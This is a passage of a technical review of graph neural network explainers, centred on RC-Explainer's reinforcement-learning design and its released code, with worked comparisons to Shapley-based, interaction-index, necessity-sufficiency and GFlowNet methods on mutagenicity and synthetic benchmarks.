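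In this design, the chosen edges affect the scores only through $z_S$, which is the same for every candidate. This limits how the policy can rank candidates. For example, 1,4-dinitrobenzene is a ring with two nitro groups on opposite sides. If the input encodes both nitrogen–oxygen bonds in a nitro group alike, all four of these bonds are equivalent by symmetry, so $g$ represents them identically. After the policy has chosen one, the other three must receive equal scores. The policy therefore cannot rank the bond that completes the half-finished group above the other two, even if completing the group has a much larger effect.

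Wang and colleagues trace the policy's choices for one molecule with two nitro groups. The policy first selects one nitrogen–oxygen bond from each group, then the other bond from each. They present this as evidence that the sequential process identifies coalitions of edges. The same order could come from a policy that simply ranks every nitrogen–oxygen bond above all other bonds.

### Learning from the rewards

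Backpropagation cannot pass through the random draw that selects an edge. Wang and colleagues therefore train the policy with REINFORCE, an algorithm that needs only the reward and the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action. Their objective is

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{G}\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[R(S_{k-1}, e_k)\,\log P_\phi(e_k \mid S_{k-1}, \hat y)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for all the policy's weights and the averages run over training graphs and steps. A positive reward pushes up the probability of the chosen edge, a negative reward pushes it down, and a larger reward pushes harder.

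Suppose an untrained policy has already selected one nitrogen–oxygen bond and gives each of the other 30 bonds a probability of 3.33%. It draws the second nitrogen–oxygen bond and receives a reward of 1.277. With a softmax and equal probabilities, the gradient of $\log P$ is $1 - P$ with respect to the chosen bond's score and $-P$ with respect to each other score. If the step size is 0.1, the chosen score rises by 0.1 × 1.277 × 0.967, or 0.123, and the others fall by 0.004. The chosen bond's probability rises to 3.77%. In the other example, the reward of −0.879 would reduce the carbon–carbon bond's probability from 3.33% to 3.06%.

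This calculation treats each score as a number that can change independently. In practice, training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, so an update from one molecule also changes the scores of similar bonds in other molecules. Wang and colleagues train on 80% of the dataset, about 3,470 molecules, and hold back the rest for tuning and testing. They say this shared training gives the policy a global view of the target model. The policy can learn which kinds of edge have tended to earn high rewards for each class.

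The class term has less influence on learning than its size suggests. If every candidate at some step would leave the prediction at "mutagenic", they all receive the same +1. An equal bonus for every action cancels out on average when the policy draws its own actions, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and cannot all rise:

$$\sum_e P_\phi(e)\,\nabla_\phi \log P_\phi(e) = \nabla_\phi \sum_e P_\phi(e) = 0$$

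At such a step, the edge effects determine what the policy learns. The class term dominates when only some candidates produce the original class.

REINFORCE usually multiplies the log-probability of an action by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, so an early action gets credit for later rewards it makes possible. Wang and colleagues' objective uses only the current step's reward. Suppose the target model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.40 for an empty graph. Adding bond A or B alone leaves the probability at 0.40, but adding both raises it to 0.95. Bond C alone raises it to 0.45, and adding A or B after C doesn't change it. The first-step reward is −0.882 for C and −1 for A, so the policy learns to start with C. But if two bonds are selected, the total reward is −1 + 1.865 = 0.865 for A then B, compared with −1.882 for C then A.

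A policy trained on immediate rewards learns to predict what greedy search would choose. Wang and colleagues describe the training as optimising the rewards from a whole sequence, but their printed objective gives a poor first step no credit for making a better second step possible.

### The released code

The code that Wang and colleagues released differs from the method in their paper in ways that affect both the reward and the policy. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for GNN论文笔记*, a set of third-party reading notes in Chinese, quotes the code's main functions. The repository may have changed since the original experiments, so the quoted code may not be the version that produced the published results.

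In the quoted code, the reward for the standard setting is

$$R_k = \sum_c p(c \mid G)\,\ln p(c \mid S_k) \;\pm\; 1 \;+\; 0.97\,R_{k-1}$$

if the variable named "full_subgraph_pred" holds the prediction for the full graph, as its name and role suggest. The sum runs over all classes, and the formula does not subtract the corresponding term for the previous subgraph. It therefore measures how closely the new subgraph reproduces the full prediction, without isolating the change due to the new edge. The code then adds 97% of the previous step's reward.

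Under the same assumption as before, and with no reward carried into the first step, the reward for the first nitrogen–oxygen bond is ln 0.72 + 1 = 0.671. The reward for the second is ln 0.95 + 1 + 0.97 × 0.671 = 1.600, compared with 1.277 under the printed formula. For the nitrogen–carbon bond followed by the carbon–carbon bond, the second reward is −4.156 instead of −0.879.

In a two-class problem where $p(\hat y \mid G) = 1$, both changes shift every candidate's reward by the same amount at any one step, so they do not affect which edge has the highest reward. They can affect whether that reward is positive. Suppose the policy starts with the nitrogen–carbon bond and then finds an edge that raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.80. The printed reward is 1.948, but the coded reward is −1.329 because the poor first choice still lowers it.

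The factor of 0.97 resembles a discount factor, which reinforcement-learning algorithms commonly use to give later rewards less weight when crediting earlier actions. Here it works in the opposite direction and passes earlier rewards on to later actions, so in the example with bonds A, B and C, choosing A first would still receive no credit for making B useful.

The quoted policy also chooses edges uniformly at random during training, whereas the printed version samples them from the policy's own probabilities. Uniform sampling explores more widely, but a bonus given equally to every edge no longer cancels out. With two candidate edges whose rewards are 1.277 and 1.000, sampling from the policy pushes the better edge's probability towards 1. With uniform sampling and a softmax output, the objective is highest when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards, which gives 56% and 44%.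 The better edge still ranks first, but its probability is much lower.

The softmax is commented out in the quoted scoring function. The loss takes the logarithm of the action probabilities, so the training loop presumably converts the raw scores to positive numbers.

In one departure from the printed design, the code gives the policy more information by rerunning the graph network at every step on the edges not yet chosen and using the result to represent the candidates. For example, once the policy has chosen one nitrogen–oxygen bond in 1,4-dinitrobenzene, the nitrogen in that bond no longer receives a message from that oxygen. The other bond in the same nitro group then has a different representation from the two bonds in the other nitro group, so the policy can learn to complete a group. The code also replaces $z_S$ with the difference between the summaries of the full graph and the current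 subgraph, which describes what the subgraph still lacks.

The definition of an edge may differ too. Comments in the quoted code record 4,016 candidate edges for a batch of 64 molecules, or about 63 per molecule, which is twice the average number of bonds. Graph software often stores a bond as two directed edges, one in each direction. Each action therefore seems to add only one of these, in which case a highlighted "edge" is half a bond.

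The code selects the scoring network by the graph's stored label, while Wang and colleagues define $\hat y$ as the target model's prediction. If the stored label is the true class, then whenever the target model is wrong, the policy would select edges as evidence for a class the model did not predict. The test function sets the accuracy for the full graph to 100% without running the model, which is correct only if the stored labels match the predictions. The researchers may therefore have excluded misclassified graphs or replaced their labels in an earlier step.

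Wang and colleagues also tune the form of the reward. One option in the code, called "binary", keeps the ±1 term, adds the carried-over reward, and drops the log-probability. A policy trained with it learns which edges keep the predicted class correct, but not how much each one changes the probability. In the appendix, they report the mutual-information form as the final setting for Reddit and a synthetic dataset.

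### Measured effects and predicted effects

During training, the target model runs on each new subgraph, and its output determines the reward. The rewards therefore come from real interventions, even if the code combines the outputs differently from the published formula. On a new graph, the trained policy chooses edges without measuring the target model's output on each subgraph.

The quoted test function passes the graph and the current set of edges to the policy, adds the edge with the highest score, and repeats. It calls the target model separately, only when the subgraph reaches a multiple of 10% of the edges, to check whether the prediction is still correct. The result does not affect which edge the function adds next. To explain a molecule, the method needs the target model only for the class $\hat y$, which takes one run on the full graph.

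At each step, the policy runs its own graph network, $g$, which may be related to the target model. The appendix lists the same architecture and layer sizes for $g$ and the target model on all three datasets it covers, and the code passes a graph network, either trained or untrained, to the explainer when creating it. If $g$ began as a copy of the target model, the policy would start with useful information about the target's internal numbers. But $g$ has trainable weights while the target's weights stay fixed, so the two could differ by the end of training. Even if $g$ were an exact copy, the policy would not compare predictions with and without each candidate edge.

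RC-Explainer's explanation of a new graph is therefore a prediction about which edges have large effects, based on which choices earned rewards in the training graphs. Causal Screening instead measures the effect of each edge it considers in the graph being explained. RC-Explainer is closer to PGExplainer and Gem, whose trained networks also estimate which edges matter in a new graph.

A trained policy may choose the wrong edges for an unusual molecule. Suppose nitro groups usually affect a target model's output, but have no effect when a certain ring is present, and the model then predicts "mutagenic" because of the ring. A policy trained on few such molecules could still select the nitrogen–oxygen bonds. Causal Screening would show that adding those bonds to the ring has no effect.

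The policy's probabilities do not reveal this kind of error because they do not estimate effect size. They must sum to 1 over the remaining candidates, so ten equally influential edges could receive at most 10% each, however large their effects. The last remaining edge receives 100% even if it has no effect.

A user can easily measure the effect of each edge afterwards. For a four-edge explanation, they can run the target model on the empty reference and then on the subgraphs of one, two, three and four edges. Those five outputs, together with the full-graph probability, give each edge's effect in the order the policy added it. Wang and colleagues do something similar in their traced example, printing the reward for each step alongside the policy's probabilities. The extra runs would show whether a selected edge has no effect or lowers the probability, but finding a better edge that the policy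 passed over would require trying the alternatives.

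## How are the joint effects of edges told apart from their separate effects?

An edge's effect can depend on which other edges are already in the graph. When two edges together raise the probability of "mutagenic", some of the rise may come from each edge separately, and some, called the interaction, may come only from the combination.

Let $v(S)$ be the natural logarithm of the probability that the target model gives to the original class when its input contains only the edges in $S$. For edges $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

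$$I(a,b) = v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\emptyset)$$

The interaction between edges $a$ and $b$ is their joint effect, $v(ab) - v(\emptyset)$, minus their separate effects, $v(a) - v(\emptyset)$ and $v(b) - v(\emptyset)$. It is positive when the joint effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects, and negative when the edges partly duplicate each other. RC-Explainer's edge effects are differences in $v$ multiplied by $p(\hat y \mid G)$, which is 1 in the examples below.

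### When the model needs both edges, and when either will do

For example, either of two target models could classify a graph with two edges. The AND model outputs 0.9 for the class if both edges are present and 0.1 otherwise. The OR model outputs 0.9 if at least one edge is present and 0.1 if neither is.

| | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with no edge, one edge, both edges | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 |
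| Effect of the edge added first | 0 | 2.197 |
| Effect of the edge added second | 2.197 | 0 |
| Total effect | 2.197 | 2.197 |
| Shapley value of each edge | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Interaction | +2.197 | −2.197 |

In either model, only one step changes the output, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, an effect of ln 9, or 2.197. In the AND model, the edge added second gets the whole effect. Adding $a$ and then $b$ gives $a$ an effect of 0 and $b$ an effect of 2.197, and reversing the order swaps the two numbers. In the OR model, the edge added first gets the whole effect.

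RC-Explainer's edge effects add up to the same total in any order. Here the total is 2.197 for both models, so it doesn't distinguish them. The interaction does, because it is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 − ln 0.1 + ln 0.1 = 2.197 for the AND model and ln 0.9 − ln 0.9 − ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 = −2.197 for the OR model.

Wang and colleagues write that their stepwise effect "explicitly assesses" a new edge's interactions with the edges already chosen. The effect does include them:

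$$v(ab) - v(a) = [v(b) - v(\emptyset)] + I(a,b)$$

But it gives only the sum of the two terms on the right. If $b$ has an effect of 2.197 after $a$, it might have the same effect alone, with no interaction, or no effect alone and depend entirely on $a$. Running the target model on $b$ alone would distinguish these cases. Causal Screening already has that output, because its first step tries every edge alone. A user of RC-Explainer would need an extra run.

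Wang and colleagues call the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in a nitro group a typical coalition, because adding the second bond to the first raises the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.72 to 0.95. Calculating the interaction also requires the probabilities for the second bond alone and for the empty graph. Suppose the second bond alone also gives 0.72, as it would if the input encodes the two bonds alike, and the empty graph gives 0.40.

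| Scale | Interaction of the two bonds |
|---|---|
| Probability, $p$ | −0.09 |
| Log-probability, $\ln p$ | −0.31 |
| Log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$ | +0.65 |

On the log-probability scale, which RC-Explainer uses, the two bonds partly duplicate each other, as they would for any empty-graph probability below about 0.546. On the log-odds scale, the same outputs show a positive interaction. Probabilities cannot rise above 1, so a second edge can add little to a probability of 0.72, whereas log-odds have no upper limit. For the AND and OR models, the sign of the interaction is the same on all three scales because each model has only two possible outputs.

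### What immediate rewards miss

In the AND model, adding either edge alone to an empty graph has no effect, so greedy search and RC-Explainer, which uses immediate rewards, can both miss the pair, as in the earlier example with bonds A, B and C. Training on many graphs may partly make up for this. When a policy receives a high reward for completing a nitro group, the update also tends to raise the scores of similar bonds, including the one it should have picked first. The policy could then learn to start with a nitrogen–oxygen bond even if that bond has no effect alone. This would help with patterns that recur across the training graphs, but not with an unusual pair in a single molecule.

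### Adding edges and deleting them

An explainer can also start from the full graph and delete edges. Each change has the following effects in the two models above, where a deletion's effect is the fall in $v$.

| Change | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Add $a$ to the empty graph | 0 | 2.197 |
| Delete $a$ from the full graph | 2.197 | 0 |
| Delete $b$ once $a$ is gone | 0 | 2.197 |

Deleting one edge at a time from the intact graph shows that the AND model needs both edges. In the OR model, deleting either edge has no effect while the other remains, so scoring edges by single deletions would rate both as irrelevant. A method that deletes edges in sequence would remove one without changing the prediction and then have to keep the other. The resulting explanation preserves the prediction but doesn't show that the deleted edge would have worked equally well.

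Gem scores edges by deleting each one alone from the full graph, so it has this weakness with interchangeable edges. CastX, a reinforcement-learning explainer whose policy deletes edges, also starts from the full graph. RC-Explainer and Causal Screening start with no edges and have the opposite weakness.

Comparing an edge's effect in the full graph with its effect in the empty graph can reveal interactions. In a two-edge graph, the drop in the model's output when $a$ is deleted from the full graph, minus the rise when $a$ is added to the empty one, equals the interaction between the two edges. In a larger graph, this difference is the sum of all the interactions that involve $a$, including those among three or more edges. For a molecule with 31 bonds, the comparison takes 64 runs: the full graph, the empty graph, 31 graphs with a single bond and 31 with a single bond deleted. A large difference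 shows that a bond's effect depends on which other bonds are present, but not which of them are responsible. A difference of zero does not rule out interactions, because positive and negative ones can cancel.

### Shapley values and SubgraphX

A Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging an edge's effect over every possible order. Shapley values divide the total effect fairly, in the sense that they sum to the total and are equal for interchangeable edges. In the AND model, each edge has an effect of 0 in one order and 2.197 in the other, so its Shapley value is 1.099. The OR model gives the same value, so Shapley values cannot show whether both edges are needed or either one is enough.

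*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to whole subgraphs. Its method, SubgraphX, starts from the full graph and removes one node at a time, along with its edges. If the graph splits into disconnected pieces, SubgraphX keeps only the largest, so every candidate explanation is connected. The possible removals form a tree that is too large to explore completely, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, which makes repeated passes down the tree and favours branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried.

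SubgraphX scores a candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, treating the whole subgraph as one player and each node close enough to exchange messages with it as another. It samples sets of these nearby nodes and runs the target model on each set with and without the candidate. It sets the features of absent nodes to zero but leaves their edges in place, so in a graph convolutional network the degrees stay the same and the remaining messages keep their weights.

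Treating a subgraph as one player gives a group credit for what its members do together, but it does not distinguish the AND model from the OR model. With $a$ and $b$ as the players, the pair scores 2.197 and a single edge scores 1.099 in both models. SubgraphX uses probabilities instead of their logarithms, which changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.4 but not the ranking. If the explanation could include both edges, SubgraphX would choose the pair for both models, although one edge is enough for the OR model.

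The search is slow. With the published settings, scoring the branches at one point in the tree can take 2,400 model runs, because there are up to 12 branches, each branch needs 100 samples, and each sample needs two runs. On 50 molecules averaging about 25 atoms, Yuan and colleagues report that the search took 77.8 seconds per molecule, compared with 16.2 for GNNExplainer. PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. Calculating the Shapley values exactly, even with only the nearby nodes as players, took more than ten hours.

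Yuan and colleagues also report that SubgraphX is 11 times as fast as a version that samples from all the nodes in the graph. But that version drew 1,000 samples per score instead of 100, which could account for most of the difference.

### Interaction indices

An interaction index reports a number for each group of players as well as for each player. For a pair, it starts from the four-term formula and adds a set $T$ of other edges that are already present:

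$$\Delta_{ab}(T) = v(T \cup ab) - v(T \cup a) - v(T \cup b) + v(T)$$

The interaction between two edges depends on $T$. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 when three edges, $a$, $b$ and $c$, are all present, and 0.1 otherwise. With $T$ empty, the interaction of $a$ and $b$ is zero, because $c$ is still missing. With $c$ in $T$, it is 2.197. The Shapley interaction index averages over all such sets and gives each pair 1.099, so the three pairs sum to 3.296, which is more than the total effect of 2.197. The Shapley–Taylor index uses different weights and gives each pair 0.732, so the three pairs sum to the total effect.

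The Möbius interaction of a set of edges is the part of the set's effect that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. In the AND model, the interaction is 0 for each single edge and 2.197 for the pair. In the OR model, it is 2.197 for each single edge and −2.197 for the pair. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the edges in its set, so each edge gets 0 + 1.099 in the AND model and 2.197 − 1.099 in the OR model. The two models look alike because both sums are about 1.099.

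The Möbius interactions contain everything the model's outputs can show about joint effects, but a molecule with 31 bonds has about 2.1 billion of them. Measuring the interaction of every pair with no other edges present takes only 497 runs: one on the empty graph, 31 on single bonds and 465 on pairs. However, these runs would miss the three-edge pattern above.

Message passing can greatly reduce the computation needed for the exact calculation. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a node's final numbers depend only on nodes within a few steps of it. If the readout and the output layer are both linear, the model's raw score for a class (its logit) is a sum of contributions from the individual nodes. Nodes that never fall within the same neighbourhood then have no interaction in that score,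 so the method doesn't need to calculate any between them.

The GraphSHAP-IQ algorithm explained a 30-atom molecule with 7,693 model runs instead of about a billion. It masks atoms by replacing their features with an average, and does not delete bonds. The reduction in model runs shrinks as neighbourhoods grow, falling on the mutagenicity dataset from a factor of about 100,000 for one-layer networks to about 100 for three-layer networks. With a non-linear readout, distant nodes can interact, and the algorithm is no longer exact.

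For that molecule, Muschalik and colleagues found that the interactions within the nitro groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms did separately. In another molecule, which contained a benzene ring, the largest positive Möbius interaction was among all six carbon atoms of the ring, so a method limited to pairs could not have isolated it.

Their results are on the logit scale, which affects what an interaction of zero means. Suppose two distant nitro groups each add 4.394 to the log-odds of "mutagenic", which start at −2.197. The probability is 0.1 with neither group, 0.9 with one and 0.9986 with both. The interaction is exactly zero on the log-odds scale but −2.093 on the log-probability scale, almost the same as in the OR model. The network adds the evidence from the two groups independently, but either group is enough for a confident prediction.

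MAGE, the method in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), reduces the work by running the target model only on connected subgraphs. It scores a disconnected set by adding the model's outputs for its separate pieces, partly because disconnected graphs may be unlike anything in the training data. Two distant nitro groups can therefore interact only in sets that include a path between them. Because the index imposes this rule, a missing interaction between separate pieces is not a finding about the target model.

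MAGE adds up the pairwise interactions and single-node effects within candidate groups and selects the groups with the largest totals. These totals can be negative. When Bui and colleagues inserted a five-node ring into a graph that the model classified by its grid pattern, MAGE identified the grid as supporting the prediction and the ring as counting against it.

An exact calculation still takes exponential time, so MAGE samples 200 random orders. On two datasets of sentences represented as graphs, it needed about 2,000 and 3,000 model queries, while SubgraphX needed 255,000 and 312,000. MAGE needs fewer queries mainly because it calculates the pairwise values once and reuses them for every candidate group, whereas SubgraphX calculates a new Shapley value for each subgraph it considers.

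*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) trains a simpler model to imitate the target model's outputs on subsets of nodes, using a few queries. It can then calculate Shapley values and interactions exactly, but only for the simpler model. Their accuracy for the target model depends on how closely the two models' outputs match, including on subsets not used in training.

### Necessity and sufficiency together

Instead of measuring interactions, an explainer can look for edges that are both necessary and sufficient. The smallest explanation under each requirement differs between the AND and OR models:

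| Requirement | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation alone preserves the prediction | Both edges | Either edge |
| Removing the explanation overturns the prediction | Either edge | Both edges |
| Both of the above | Both edges | Both edges |

CF-GNNExplainer searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. In the AND model, removing either edge is enough, so its explanation could include one edge and omit the other.

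Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, combine the two requirements in a method called NSEG. It aims to maximise the probability that the model predicts the original class with the explanation and a different class without it. In general, the separate probabilities do not determine this joint probability, so NSEG maximises a lower bound:

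$$\max\{0,\; P(\text{necessary}) + P(\text{sufficient}) - 1\}$$

If each probability is 0.9, the two events must overlap with a probability of at least 0.8. For an explanation $S$ made up of edges, the bound becomes $p(\hat y \mid S)$ minus the model's average probability for $\hat y$ without $S$, or zero if that difference is negative. If "without $S$" means the rest of the graph, one edge alone scores 0 in both models (0.1 − 0.1 in one and 0.9 − 0.9 in the other), and the pair scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in both. NSEG therefore finds all the relevant edges in each case, but its score doesn't show how they combine, whereas comparing the smallest sufficient set with the smallest necessary set would.

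The formal definition has a different meaning for "without $S$": it includes every set of edges other than exactly $S$. Cai and colleagues suggest treating all of these as equally likely when nothing more is known. For a graph with $m$ edges, the average probability over the other sets is then

$$\frac{F - p(\hat y \mid S)}{2^m - 1}$$

where $F$ is the sum of the probabilities over all $2^m$ sets. $F$ is the same whichever explanation the method considers, so the bound never falls as $p(\hat y \mid S)$ rises, and nothing else about $S$ affects it. Under that assumption, the method would rank explanations by sufficiency alone. The algorithm avoids this by sampling near the complement of the explanation. It gives each edge a mask weight $M$ between 0 and 1, as GNNExplainer does, and uses $1 - M$ plus random noise to represent the graph without the explanation.

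In their mutagenicity experiments, Cai and colleagues rounded the mask weights to 0 or 1. Removing the edges in NSEG's explanations changed 97.9% of predictions, while keeping only those edges changed 0.8%. For a version trained for necessity alone, the figures were 75.3% and 79.2%. That version did worse even on necessity, so rounding may have damaged its masks. For CF², an earlier method that balances necessity and sufficiency with a weight set by the user, the figures were 96.6% and 0.8%. Considering both requirements clearly helped on this dataset, but NSEG's probability bound improved little on CF²'s weighted balance.

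NSEG optimises a new mask for every graph. Each update requires at least two runs of the target model to explain edges, or four to explain edges and node features together, plus backpropagation through the model. Cai and colleagues do not report running times.

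## Is reinforcement learning needed, and what other learned policies exist?

One reason to train a policy is to avoid the cost of greedy search. To choose $K$ edges from a graph with $m$ edges, greedy search needs this many runs of the target model:

$$m + (m-1) + \dots + (m-K+1) = Km - \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

This gives the 118 runs counted earlier for choosing four of a molecule's 31 bonds, and 33,930 runs for choosing 60 of the 595 edges in an average Reddit graph. The table lists these counts beside the times per graph that Wang and colleagues report, which are presumably in seconds, though they print no unit.

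| | Molecule, 4 of 31 edges | Reddit graph, 60 of 595 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, runs of the target model | 118 | 33,930 |
| RC-Explainer, time per graph | 0.680 | 23.8 |
| GNNExplainer, time per graph | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| PGExplainer, time per graph | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Gradient method, time per graph | 0.011 | 0.008 |

RC-Explainer scores every remaining edge at every step, but it uses a small scoring network instead of running the target model. To choose 60 edges from a Reddit graph, it still has to score 33,930 candidates. PGExplainer scores each edge only once, which helps explain why it takes about a thousandth of the time. On these graphs, RC-Explainer is also 11 times slower than GNNExplainer, which optimises a new mask for every graph. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowness to the number of candidates and suggest discarding unlikely edges in advance.

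### The missing comparison with greedy search

Wang and colleagues write that RC-Explainer is more efficient than exhaustive greedy search, but their main tables don't include greedy search. The tables compare RC-Explainer with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, CXPlain, PGM-Explainer and two gradient methods.

Their gradient times give a rough estimate of how long one run of the target model takes, because a gradient method needs one run and one backward pass. For a molecule, 118 runs in a row at 0.011 seconds each would take 1.3 seconds, about twice as long as RC-Explainer. For a Reddit graph, 33,930 runs at 0.008 seconds each would take 271 seconds, about 11 times as long as RC-Explainer. But the candidates at one step do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can evaluate them together. A molecule would then need four batches of about 30 small graphs, which might well take less than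 RC-Explainer's 0.68 seconds.

The reported times may instead cover a ranking of all the edges, which the paper's accuracy curves require. A full greedy ranking takes 496 runs for the molecule and 177,310 for the Reddit graph, so the comparison would then favour the policy more strongly.

Comparing RC-Explainer directly with greedy search would also show where RC-Explainer's accuracy comes from. Greedy search measures the same stepwise edge effects but has no policy to predict them. If greedy search were equally accurate, the policy would add only speed. If greedy search were more accurate, using the policy would mean giving up accuracy for speed. If RC-Explainer were more accurate, its policy would have learned something from other graphs that the immediate effects in one graph don't show, such as which bond to choose first when two bonds matter only together.

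A fair comparison would give greedy search the same beam as the learned policy, because the appendix lists a beam search setting of 8 for Reddit and a synthetic dataset. Beam search keeps and extends several partial explanations at once, so it could improve the results even with a mediocre policy.

### Policies that build other things

XGNN, from 2020, uses a policy to generate a new graph that is typical of a class, rather than to select a subgraph of the input. The policy earns a reward when the target model gives the generated graph a high probability of belonging to that class. The result might show what the model treats as a typical mutagenic molecule, but it does not explain the prediction for any particular molecule. Wang and colleagues point out that the generated structure may not occur in the input graph.

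MEG (2021) edits a molecule until the prediction changes, and its reward also favours staying close to the original. The explanation is the difference between the original and edited molecules. Both methods can add atoms and bonds that no input contains, so they have far more possibilities to search than an explainer that selects from 31 existing bonds.

*CiRLExplainer* (Hu, Qian and Wu, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with causal attribution, as does *CastX*. Like OrphicX, it treats node attributes as confounders. Adjusting for these attributes is unnecessary when estimating an edge's effect in one graph, but might be needed when averaging effects over many graphs.

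### Growing a connected subgraph

RG-Explainer selects part of the input graph by adding nodes instead of edges, and it keeps the selection connected. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2021) divides the task into choosing a starting node, growing the subgraph and deciding when to stop.

To explain a node's label, RG-Explainer starts from that node. To explain a whole graph's label, it chooses a starting node using a second network, the locator, which scores every node from the target model's final embeddings of the node and the graph. The locator is trained to give high scores to nodes from which the policy grows high-reward explanations.

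At each step, the policy can add any node that touches the current subgraph. It marks the starting node and the nodes already in the subgraph, then passes messages between the chosen nodes and the candidates. A candidate's score can therefore depend on exactly which nodes the policy has chosen. RC-Explainer's design, as printed, does not fully allow this. Stopping is also an action with its own score, so the explanation's size can vary from graph to graph.

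The reward comes only when the subgraph is complete:

$$R(S) = -\big(L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{size}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{radius}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{sim}}\big)$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ measures how much the target model's output on the subgraph differs from its original output. The other terms penalise large subgraphs, nodes far from the start, and a starting node whose representation differs from the original. RG-Explainer judges an early choice by completing the partial subgraph several times (five in the published settings) with the current policy and averaging the final rewards.

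This gives credit for delayed effects. In the earlier example, bonds A and B raise the probability to 0.95 only together, while any pair that includes C gives 0.45. RC-Explainer's immediate reward favours starting with C. Suppose instead that a policy with RG-Explainer's kind of reward picks the second bond at random. If we ignore the penalties and the connection rule, starting with A or B gives an average reward of −0.42, the mean of ln 0.95 and ln 0.45, while starting with C gives −0.80, so the policy would learn to start with A or B.

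Shan and colleagues tested RG-Explainer on six standard datasets with annotated motifs, such as houses, cycles and nitro groups. They measured AUC, the chance that a motif edge ranks above an edge from elsewhere; a random ranking scores about 0.5. RG-Explainer scored higher than both GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on five of the six. The clearest gain was on Tree-Grid, where it scored 0.927 and GNNExplainer scored 0.714. On the mutagenicity dataset, it scored 0.873 and PGExplainer scored 0.847, a small difference given that PGExplainer's standard deviation over ten runs was 0.081.

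A connected explanation depends heavily on where it starts. If the first node is outside the motif, the policy has to include irrelevant nodes to reach it. The locator chose a node inside the motif for about 84% of the molecules but only 66% of the graphs in BA-2motifs, a synthetic dataset whose motifs are houses and five-node cycles.

Before reinforcement learning, Shan and colleagues pre-train RG-Explainer's policy to reproduce the neighbourhood within three steps of each starting node, adding one node at a time. In their supplement, leaving out this stage reduces the AUC to 0.5 on both Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, and from 0.873 to 0.683 on the molecules. Reinforcement learning alone therefore did no better than chance on two of the six datasets. The ablation has no version with pre-training alone, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning adds.

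Shan and colleagues criticise search methods for relying on hand-crafted criteria, but their own reward contains three penalties with hand-set weights. Removing one of these, the size penalty, raised the AUC on Tree-Cycles from 0.787 to 0.851.

### Sampling explanations in proportion to reward

*DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces GFlowExplainer, which keeps RG-Explainer's locator, connected growth and stop action. It trains its policy to sample each possible subgraph with a probability proportional to that subgraph's reward, whereas RG-Explainer trains its policy to maximise expected reward. GFlowExplainer can therefore return several good explanations of one prediction.

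The underlying model, a generative flow network, treats reward like water flowing through pipes. The flow starts at the initial node, divides at every choice and ends at the finished subgraphs. For each subgraph $s'$, the flow in must match the reward or the flow out:

$$\sum_{s} F(s \to s') = \begin{cases} r(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is finished} \\ \sum_{s''} F(s' \to s'') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

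The sum on the left covers every subgraph $s$ that becomes $s'$ when the policy adds one node. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. The policy then chooses each node with probability equal to its share of the outgoing flow.

The sum over $s$ matters because the policy can often build the same subgraph in different orders. Suppose two finished subgraphs both have a reward of 0.9, but the first can be built in two orders and the second in only one. A method that sampled *sequences* in proportion to reward would return the first subgraph twice as often. The flow equation adds the flows from the first subgraph's two orders, so the policy samples both subgraphs equally often.

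To calculate the sum, GFlowExplainer must identify which nodes it could have added last. It excludes any node whose removal would split the subgraph, since the subgraph has to be connected at every step. It tracks these nodes in a matrix, which it updates after each addition instead of rechecking the whole subgraph.

The reward is the exponential of the negative prediction loss. The printed formula swaps the two probability distributions and omits a minus sign, apparently by mistake. If the loss is defined in the usual way and the target model originally gave its predicted class a probability of 1, the reward equals the probability the model assigns to that class when its input is only the subgraph.

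Such rewards do not vary much, so sampling favors the best explanation only weakly. If one subgraph has a reward of 0.95 and 19 others have 0.40, proportional sampling returns the best one only 11% of the time. Raising every reward to the tenth power would increase this to 99.7%, but the samples would lose the variety that distinguishes the method.

GFlowExplainer nevertheless has the highest average AUC on five of the six datasets:

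| Dataset | GFlowExplainer | RG-Explainer | RG-Explainer, no pre-training | DEGREE | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.993 | 0.974 |
| BA-Community | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.684 | 0.957 | 0.884 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.500 | 0.902 | 0.574 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.982 | 0.927 | 0.500 | 0.925 | 0.673 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.854 | 0.615 | 0.503 | 0.755 | 0.133 |
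| Mutagenicity | 0.882 | 0.832 | 0.623 | 0.773 | 0.843 |

DEGREE explains a prediction without a policy, by splitting it into contributions from different parts of the graph. It scores higher than RG-Explainer on four of the six datasets, so using a policy does not guarantee better explanations, even on small motifs that recur throughout the data.

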